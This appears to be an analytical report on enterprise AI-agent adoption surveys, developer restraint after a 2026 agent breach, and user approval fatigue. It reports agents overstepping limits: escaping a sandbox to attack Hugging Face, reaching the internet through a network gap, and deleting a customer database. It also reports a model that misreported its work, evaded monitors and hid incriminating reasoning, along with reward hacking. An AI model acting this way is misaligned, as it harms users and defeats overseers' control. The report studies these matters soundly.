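A company that left its policy unchanged may still have corrected the software, retrained staff or found that its existing rules were adequate and somebody had ignored them. IBM's definition of an incident included data exposure, security breaches and bad decisions based on AI as well as agent failures, so the 80 per cent is not the share of companies whose agents had failed.

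The 40 per cent figure also needs to be compared with the rate among companies that had no incident, which may have rewritten their AI policies that year because the technology was changing and they were using more of it. If a quarter of them did, incidents would explain much less of the change than the 40 per cent suggests. In the same survey, 75 per cent of executives expected agents to make some decisions autonomously by 2027, while 37 per cent said their governance was designed to grow with the number of agents.

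### How much companies let agents do

Surveys of current practice show more caution. Deloitte, the consulting firm, surveyed 501 US leaders between April and June 2026. Forty-two per cent of their organisations were testing a few agents or running a few deployments, 43 per cent were expanding agents across departments, and 15 per cent were using many agents that worked together at scale. Seventy per cent of the leaders named an inability to trust and govern agents as an obstacle, about as many as named poor data or the cost and complexity of integration. Distrust was therefore common before the summer's break-ins became public.

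Deloitte's 15 per cent measures the scale and coordination of agents, not their autonomy. A company could let a single agent issue refunds without supervision and still be in the 42 per cent.

A survey by Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology services company, comes closer to measuring autonomy. It covered more than 1,300 leaders in 25 countries, and only 10 per cent of their organisations let agents make decisions across several business functions without a person's approval, according to Sostav, a Russian trade publication. That figure still excludes companies that let agents act without approval in only one department.

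Infosys, another Indian technology services company, worked with the analysts at HFS Research to survey 505 decision makers at very large companies. *Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control* (Daher, Fersht and Biswas, 2026) reports that 60 per cent kept their most advanced agents to simple, rules-based tasks. That is the paper's own description of two survey answers combined. Twenty-nine per cent said that their best agent "executes one task", such as generating a report, and 31 per cent said that it "handles multi-step logic", such as processing an invoice and sending it for approval. The remaining 40 per cent had agents that made decisions based on context, revised their own plans or coordinated with people and other agents.

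An agent that processes invoices can do serious damage, so the 60 per cent does not measure how many companies are safe from serious failures. The answers about data are better evidence of caution. Just over half of the companies gave agents access to sensitive data only under clear rules and for particular uses, and 12 per cent were comfortable with wider access. Forty per cent of the respondents mentioned errors that could affect customers, performance or compliance as a reason for not delegating more of their own work.

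HFS also surveyed 545 executives for Genpact, which sells AI services. Genpact's *92% of Executives Say Agentic AI Will Fundamentally Change Business Operations* (2026) reports that nearly 80 per cent of organisations ran agents in supervised modes, in which people kept the final say over most actions. This agrees with the Infosys survey, but because HFS ran both, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the surveys came from separate firms.

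A survey of 3,600 managers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million seems to contradict all of this. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports that more than half said their teams' AI could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval. Much of the difference from Tata's 10 per cent probably comes from the question, which covered five categories of AI, including robotic process automation. Companies buy this software to repeat fixed steps without anyone having to approve each one.

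The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed organisations about agent autonomy by level of risk. It found that 53 per cent let agents work autonomously on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier actions, 24 per cent kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13 per cent reported full autonomy. The first group could truthfully tell one pollster that their agents act without approval and another that people approve important actions, which helps to reconcile the differing survey results. Their protection depends on judging the risk correctly beforehand. Replit's customer had given the agent an ordinary programming job, which was dangerous because the agent could reach the live database.

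### How one company can give all these answers

Suppose an insurer has ten agent projects. In March, an agent that answers customers promises several of them refunds they are not owed. After the board hears of it, the insurer cancels that project and requires approval for payments in two others. By September it has started four new projects in claims and accounting, which brings the total to 13, two of them with less autonomy than before.

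The insurer's chief technology officer could tell Salt that AI had acted outside its limits, that the company had cancelled a project, and that agents should still have some independence. The insurer would be among the 80 per cent in IBM's survey, and if it added the new approval rule to its written framework, it would also be among those that changed policy. It would not be in Deloitte's 15 per cent or Tata's 10 per cent, and it would count as growth in a survey of adoption.

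Many managers seem to want this combination. Help Net Security reports that 87 per cent of respondents in the survey of 3,600 wanted faster authorisation of AI projects, and that 91 per cent of that group also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control. People Matters reports that in a separate IBM survey, published in June, 80 per cent of technology leaders reported pressure from their chief executives.

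The added controls can reduce the overall use of agents or expand it. A second reviewer takes time, and some tasks are no longer worth giving to an agent if a person has to check every step. However, a bank that would never give an agent access to customer accounts without a spending limit and a log may do so once it has both. Amazon kept its AI tools when it added reviews after its outages, but one company's choice is not enough to show which effect is larger.

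### Sponsors, dates and missing companies

Nearly all of these sponsors sell something that the results make more attractive. Salt benefits if executives believe agents often misbehave. Deloitte, Tata, Infosys and Genpact benefit if companies believe they are not ready for agents and need help, and IBM sells both AI and advice about it. A sponsor can influence the result without anyone falsifying answers, by choosing the questions and the headline, as the Infosys report's "simple, rules-based" label illustrates.

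Osterman Research writes in *Some thoughts on Salt Security’s State of AI and API security report* (2026) that most of the research it sees and conducts finds security lagging behind the deployment of agents. The gap may well be real, but the agreement between surveys would be more persuasive if they had come from organisations with different interests. Companies that sell ways to close the gap have little reason to pay for a survey that might not find one.

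The timing of the surveys is a bigger problem for judging whether visible failures slow the use of agents. IBM's respondents described a one-year period that fell mostly before July 2026. Deloitte finished its survey for *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) in June but released the results on August 12, three weeks after OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. A reader who saw only the publication date could easily mistake the distrust of agents for a reaction to the breach.

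*Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Das and Aryan, 2026) comes close to making that mistake. The September article opens with the Hugging Face breach and attributes companies' limits on agents to fear of rogue behaviour, but its figures come from the Infosys survey published earlier in the year. Most of the business people it quotes work for companies that sell technology or security, and none describes a specific restriction their own company imposed after July. Some customers may have reacted as the article describes, but it offers little evidence that they did.

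Deloitte surveyed only organisations that were at least piloting agents, and all the companies in the Infosys survey had reached that stage too. A company that gave up agents after a bad failure would not have qualified for Deloitte's survey. Such surveys can show restrictions at companies that kept using agents, but they miss the companies that reacted most strongly. Abandonment is probably rare, given how adoption has grown, but these two surveys could not have detected it even if it were common.

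### Surveys repeated before and after July 2026

Repeating the same survey questions at intervals detects change better. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, surveys senior leaders every quarter and publishes separate global and US results. The timing of its global survey is useful because KPMG published the second-quarter results, *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), before the first disclosure and began the next survey two days after OpenAI's announcement. For that survey, *Global AI Pulse Q3 2026* (2026), it questioned 2,131 leaders in 20 countries between July 23 and August 26. The third-quarter global figures in the table come from newmoney, a Greek business site, and the US figures come from KPMG's own summary.

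| Measure | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Global: significant use of agents by employees | 28% | 34% |
| Global: average planned AI spending over the next 12 months | $188 million | $210 million |
| US: deploying agents | 53% | 62% |
| US: using or developing systems of several agents | 6% | 25% |
| US: confident of managing AI risks at scale | 57% | 73% |

Every measure rose. The global share with significant employee use of agents was 25 per cent in the first quarter, then gained 3 points before the disclosures and 6 points over the period that included them. With about 2,100 respondents in each round, chance could explain the difference between the two gains, but the result is hard to reconcile with use having fallen or stayed flat. However, leaders had at most five weeks to react before the global survey closed, and large companies often take longer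 than that to change a budget or a policy.

Globally, the share of organisations that made a senior executive or the top leadership answerable for decisions that rely on AI was 53 per cent in both quarters. In the US, 49 per cent had defined high-risk situations in which AI may not make decisions autonomously. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported 43 per cent for a similar question in an earlier round. Companies may therefore have been extending their use of agents while restricting them in the riskiest tasks, although the 6-point rise is small for this series.

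In KPMG's (2025) US series, the share of leaders who would require human oversight because they were not yet comfortable with autonomous agents rose from 45 to 61 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. The rise may not be a response to Replit's agent deleting the customer's database, although that happened in the same quarter. The share naming workforce resistance as an obstacle fell from 47 to 21 per cent at the same time, which is hard to explain by alarm about agents. A change of respondents could produce shifts this large without any company altering its practice.

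KPMG's inconsistent descriptions add to the uncertainty. Its US summary describes the 62 per cent in one place as organisations deploying agents, and in another as those building, testing or deploying them. The narrower meaning is more likely, because in the survey round that Cybersecurity Dive covered, more than half were deploying agents and another 30 per cent were testing them. The jump from 6 to 25 per cent for multi-agent systems is similarly unclear, because the summary sometimes includes companies still developing them.

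Two other repeated surveys are less well timed to show the effect of Replit's failure in July. *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that the share of large companies scaling up agents had grown from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, while the share of smaller companies stayed at 22 per cent. A yearly comparison cannot isolate the effect of a single failure. PYMNTS (2026), a business news and research company, reported that nearly all the firms it surveyed in August 2025 refused to give agents any meaningful authority, but that by November almost 40 per cent of product leaders would allow some autonomous access. Both rounds came after Replit's failure. If the two samples are comparable, companies' refusal to give agents authority may last only a few months.

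### Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects

In 2025 the research firm Gartner forecast that companies would cancel more than 40 per cent of their agent projects by the end of 2027. Blake (2026), in *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey*, lists the reasons as unclear value, rising costs and governance failures. News Anyway, which takes the forecast from a Deloitte report, cites unexpected cost and complexity. Of these reasons, only governance has much to do with agents overstepping their limits. Even if the forecast proves right, it won't show that agent failures deterred companies.

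Gartner's deadline is still a year away, but the evidence so far supports the reasons it gave better than the figure it predicted. In KPMG's second-quarter global survey, 49 per cent of organisations had delayed or scaled back agents when the costs began to outweigh the benefits, and 28 per cent of the companies in the Infosys survey had seen no measurable value from agents yet. KPMG's figure also affects how Salt's 64 per cent should be read. If about half of large organisations had already held back agents over cost, Salt's executives may have restricted, delayed or cancelled some projects for reasons unrelated to misbehaviour.

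KPMG's 49 per cent and Salt's 64 per cent are shares of companies, while Gartner's forecast is for a share of projects, so neither figure can test it directly. If 100 companies have ten agent projects each and 64 companies cancel one project each, they cancel 6.4 per cent of all projects, far below Gartner's 40 per cent. If the companies instead cancel 400 of their 1,000 projects and start 600 new ones, they reach Gartner's 40 per cent but end up with 1,200 projects, a fifth more than they started with.

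## What AI developers held back and what they still released

Companies can only use agents that developers make available, so a slowdown could also start with the developers. After July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some training, and OpenAI cancelled a launch. Both continued to release more capable models.

The table lists the main events. Actions are better evidence of restraint than statements and proposals, because a chief executive can endorse a slowdown without giving anything up.

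| 2026 | Event | Kind | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI pauses some training and holds its largest run | Act of restraint | Research delays; computing power for monitoring |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Release | Monitoring of customers' use |
| September 12 | Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower progress | Proposal with one commitment | Access for outside evaluators |
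| Late September | OpenAI pauses work with its most capable models | Act of restraint | A "real competitive cost", by its own account |
| September 28 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Act of restraint | Sales from an October launch |
| November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2; OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Releases | None apparent |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces delays to training, release and internal use | Act of restraint | At least six weeks on its next model |
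| November 30 | OpenAI's leaders propose agreed limits on AI | Proposal | Disclosure of sensitive training figures |
| December 4 | Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replies | Statement and counter-proposal | Disclosure of similar figures |

### OpenAI's pauses and the release of GPT-6 Astra

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI first restricted its own researchers by stopping research jobs in which its advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It checked each job before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the newest models that the company meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on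 hold on August 26.

The new monitoring rules impose a continuing burden on OpenAI. Whenever a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools in this kind of training or in tests, automated detectors check its activity and pass anything suspicious to automated systems that investigate it more thoroughly. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it expects them to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it covers.

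OpenAI had similar monitors before July but did not run them on the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the same incident.

OpenAI would probably have slowed down somewhat even without the breach. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of safety rules first published in 2023, required it to slow work on such a model until it had the right safeguards. Astra had played no part in the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that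 OpenAI stressed its August measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. The breach's clearest effect was the immediate stop on jobs that ran code, because the agents had escaped from that kind of job.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed Astra's critical rating, which means the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

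When OpenAI released Astra, it had some grounds for thinking the model safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra had behaved better in most of the company's own tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). But Astra was also harder to monitor. It was less likely to put incriminating information in the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and it could sometimes evade them when researchers told it to try. OpenAI extended the monitoring to all customer use of Astra that involved tools, which it said took significant computing power. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations.

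### Amodei's essay and its endorsements

Senior people in the industry were already calling for a way to slow AI development. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including several executives, asked the US government to help build tools for doing so in case it became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

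Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on September 12, went further and called for an immediate slowdown. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in the Hugging Face breach a group of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. The breach therefore influenced Anthropic's position, even though the agents were OpenAI's.

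Amodei thought that slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or attack computers in ways that researchers could study. Current models can do both, so an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
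3. Democratic governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the essay and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this does not endorse any particular policy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, which left the second step without the government support that Amodei thought it needed.

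Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown would suit the company in front. Amodei's essay gives this as an advantage of coordination, since developers could do safety work without losing their commercial position. Anthropic's endorsement of a general slowdown is therefore weak evidence that it would slow down alone, though self-interest does not make its argument wrong. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

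Anthropic has since acted on its one firm commitment by starting to work with embedded evaluators, but it is less clear how fully it has met that commitment. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

### A second pause and the end of GPT-6.1 Astra

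On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to be working offline, found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, compared with ten days in July. Staff took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. OpenAI's rule allows 30 minutes for the most serious alerts, though this may not have been one of them.

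OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added more precautions. In August, by contrast, some training and testing of Astra had continued because it already met the stricter security rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the September pause as having "a real competitive cost" but does not quantify it.

Three days after disclosing that incident, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was less likely than its predecessor to give up on difficult tasks, but more likely to go beyond what the user had authorised, and it sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between safety and other qualities and said that OpenAI set a particularly high bar for models it released to users, according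 to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

This is the strongest case of restraint in 2026, because OpenAI gave up a product that it could have sold within weeks. It based the decision on test results, not on a failure during customer use. OpenAI had begun to require stronger evidence of good behaviour after July, so the breach may have influenced what it was willing to accept. But an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, and a company might have withheld it just to protect its reputation.

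OpenAI kept working on the underlying model for use in later versions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited at most two months longer than planned for a successor to GPT-6 Astra. In the meantime, they could buy other new products, including the Dots agents, which OpenAI announced the day after it confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

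### What Anthropic delayed in November

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, on November 9. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. Limiting who gets a model is a milder restraint than holding it back, and it does not stop the developer from using the model internally.

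Three weeks later Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning those more advanced than any already available. It had also delayed the full internal deployment of one such model and moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

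A six-week delay gives up nearly half of a three-month lead, and Amodei argued that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. Anthropic has continued smaller-scale work and expects to recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. The company had moved dozens of specialists to security and safety projects in recent months and was moving more than 100 others.

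Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original start date or the new one, and that Anthropic decides for itself when it is ready to resume. It also objects that the news was old, because documents filed on October 26 for the company's stock market listing had already told investors of a delay of more than a month. That filing partly answers the first objection. A company that misleads investors in such a document risks legal action, so the delay is probably real, even if its exact length is uncertain.

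Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had held back an earlier Mythos model for longer, from February to June, before the public knew of any of the summer's break-ins. Developers could evidently hold back models without a public failure, which makes it harder to attribute every later delay to the failures.

### Proposals for limits that everyone would share

On the same day as Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safeguards improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before exceeding each one. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called this "a high-level idea". Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a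 las personas* points out that the proposal does not give the first limit, name anyone to verify it or set a penalty for breaking it.

OpenAI suggested *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick to use along with other tests. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word or fragment that actually came next, the average of −ln *p* is called the loss, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it one half has a perplexity of 2. Pachocki had proposed the measure on November 22 and published OpenAI's own figures, which gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position. This put OpenAI at a real disadvantage, though a small one compared with cancelling a model.

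Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's figures and an argument against relying on the measure. Developers can make a model much more capable through reinforcement learning without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models on an index of capabilities that Anthropic uses internally:

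| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach agents to chase scores. OpenAI's investigation supports this concern. It found that a training run behind the Hugging Face breach had rewarded complex cheating.

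Kaplan preferred a combination of measures, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, embedded auditors and a waiting period before companies use a new model to build the next. Amodei wants a law to set that period at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary period is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shorter figure, so the company wants a law that also binds its rivals to require a considerably longer wait than it is willing to adopt alone.

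### Stronger models inside the companies

After Amodei's first essay, Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If they did, releases would slow while internal deployment continued, and customers would know less and less about the strongest models in use.

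Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 24, 2026) that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

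The Hugging Face breach supports Anthropic's point, since it was mostly carried out by an internal-only model with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found in tests that adding ChatGPT's standard software and instructions could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A model may therefore be more dangerous before release than after, unless the company protects its own systems at least as well as its customers'.

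In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misbehaviour by its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of their training or Anthropic's safeguards. It described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After reviewing material withheld from the public, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

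When an agent poses little risk only because its capabilities are limited, that low risk does not carry over to the next model. For example, an agent might be willing to disable a company's backups but not know how. A more capable version with the same willingness and permissions may succeed. A good safety record with earlier agents is therefore a poor reason on its own to give a newer one the same work. The developer first needs new evidence that training has removed the willingness or that the safeguards would stop the attempt.

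A second METR study, released on November 5, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. La Nación's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes the study's finding that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone. METR's data end in late October, so they cannot show whether Anthropic's later delays made any difference.

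### Restraint, or a few weeks' delay

The events support two readings. One is that visible failures led developers to show restraint. OpenAI halted research within days of discovering the breach, kept its largest training run on hold for weeks, accepted lasting overhead for monitoring and later gave up a launch. Anthropic's chief executive cited the breach as a reason to slow down, and the company then delayed its next model. The other reading is that the failures led only to essays, proposals and delays of weeks, while capabilities and use kept growing.

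OpenAI released a model with critical hacking abilities 44 days after admitting its part in the breach, and both companies released stronger models again in November. If the first reading is right, these releases need explaining. The developers may have shown restraint by improving safeguards and training rather than by stopping releases. The September alarm, which came in minutes rather than days, is good evidence that the safeguards improved, but weaker evidence that developers slowed down, because better monitoring can also make a company more willing to continue.

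The second reading explains these measures less well. A company interested only in appearances would not need to use a fifth more computing power on monitoring work that the public never sees, or to cancel a model shortly before its launch. Self-interest could explain some of this, since another breach could bring lawsuits and regulation, but the company would still be holding a model back.

The first reading is more convincing for how OpenAI trains and monitors its models, and the second is more convincing for the pace of releases. The known delays to OpenAI's launches between August and November came to weeks, or at most a couple of months, and OpenAI would have spent some of that time on safety work even without the breach. Since July, neither company has announced a long hold on a finished model that had passed its developer's tests, which would be the strongest evidence of a larger effect.

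## How users come to approve actions without checking them

Users have considerable influence over how closely agents are supervised. Many read every approval prompt at first, but later approve most of them unread or turn them off. Few set out to take more risk, but reading each new prompt seems less worthwhile after they have answered many about harmless actions.

### From the first prompt to the hundredth

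Suppose the shop owner's coding agent asks for approval 100 times a day, and one request in 1,000 would do real damage. Reading a request properly takes 15 seconds, during which the agent waits. Reading them all takes 25 minutes a day, so the owner spends more than four hours over ten working days to stop one harmful action. Approving without reading saves the 15 seconds at once and does no harm 999 times out of 1,000. The owner therefore gets constant evidence that reading is a waste of time, and may get no evidence to the contrary until the customer database is lost. Refusing takes even more effort than reading, because the owner then has to work out what the agent should do instead.

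Approval prompts can be frequent in real use. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Dangerous requests also seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that other businesses had built on its models, and estimated that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and many of them would not have needed approval in any product, so the estimate is only a rough guide to what a user sees.

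People who oversee an automatic system that nearly always works stop monitoring it properly. Psychologists call this *automation complacency*, and they studied it long before AI agents existed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency arises when a person's other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Complacency affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. People who use agents usually have such competing tasks, since they hand over a task to get on with something else.

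*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to pay less attention to approval prompts after answering many of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine and agents, both identify it as a core vulnerability. The term is narrower than normalization of deviance, which is a shared tolerance of risky practices, and a user can develop approval fatigue alone.

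### Prompts that a careful reader could not judge

Even attentive users often cannot make a good decision, because many prompts do not contain enough information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in products on the market show a raw command on a single line. The user sees the command but not what it will do. For instance, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

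*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved all actions in advance, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear. Some cases are counted in both groups. Like other incident counts, the 80 cases do not give a failure rate. The 31 cases are more informative because the user received a prompt and it did not help.

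*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also suggests that fatigue is not the whole explanation. In its experiment, 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Some participants decided on each action individually. Others had a model that allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to them, including all seven that overreached. A third group wrote standing rules beforehand, which blocked less of the overreach than either alternative. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the results, people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

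Eighteen decisions are unlikely to exhaust anyone. Some participants may simply have been happy for the agent to do more than they had asked, especially since the day was simulated and mistakes had no consequences for them. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that people would supervise agents well if they got fewer prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a version of that argument with a mathematical model in which every prompt uses up some of a person's limited attention. In the model, a safeguard that prompts the user 500 times a day can be less safe than one that does so five times. This is plausible, but a person who gets five prompts still has to understand them.

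### Where people still look closely

Users check some requests more carefully than others. Salerno and colleagues followed their 18 interviews with a survey of software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate, since people seldom notice their own attention slipping. But 76.6 per cent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 per cent at unexpected requests.

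Reading only the requests that look alarming is a sensible way to use limited attention if dangerous requests look dangerous. A user who does this will stop a command that plainly deletes a database, but may approve a script with an ordinary name that does the same thing.

People also come to approve agents' finished work more often, though this change is slower. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. They approved 27.9 per cent of the submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth. The average number of comments they left on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

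The agents may have started writing better code, which would justify approving more of it. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of quality. They argue that the fall in comments suggests less inspection, but it could also mean that reviewers found less to criticise. Experienced reviewers still approved fewer than half of the submissions. Each review covered a complete piece of work that would become part of a shared project, whereas an approval prompt usually covers one small step in a task.

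### More automatic approval and more interruptions

The best data on how supervision changes with experience come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its February study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

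These two trends are compatible because a prompt and an interruption are different ways of stopping the same mistake. If the agent is about to edit the wrong file, a new user refuses at the prompt, so there is nothing to interrupt. An experienced user who has turned prompts off sees the agent working on the wrong file and stops it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by watching and stepping in when needed instead of approving each step.

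The data fit that interpretation but also fit others. If interruptions replace refusals, interruptions should rise even when users are no more watchful, and they could rise while total corrections fell. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users approve actions individually partly because the product was set up that way.

Users also interrupt mostly for mundane reasons. In 32 per cent of cases they wanted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of those corrections may have prevented damage, but preventing damage was not among the common reasons Anthropic listed. Interrupting also works better for slow mistakes than for fast ones. A user can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but deleting a database may take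 less than a second, and Replit's customer learned of the deletion afterwards.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 per cent of prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without thinking. The approval rate alone does not prove that, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 99 per cent of requests if 99 in 100 were harmless.

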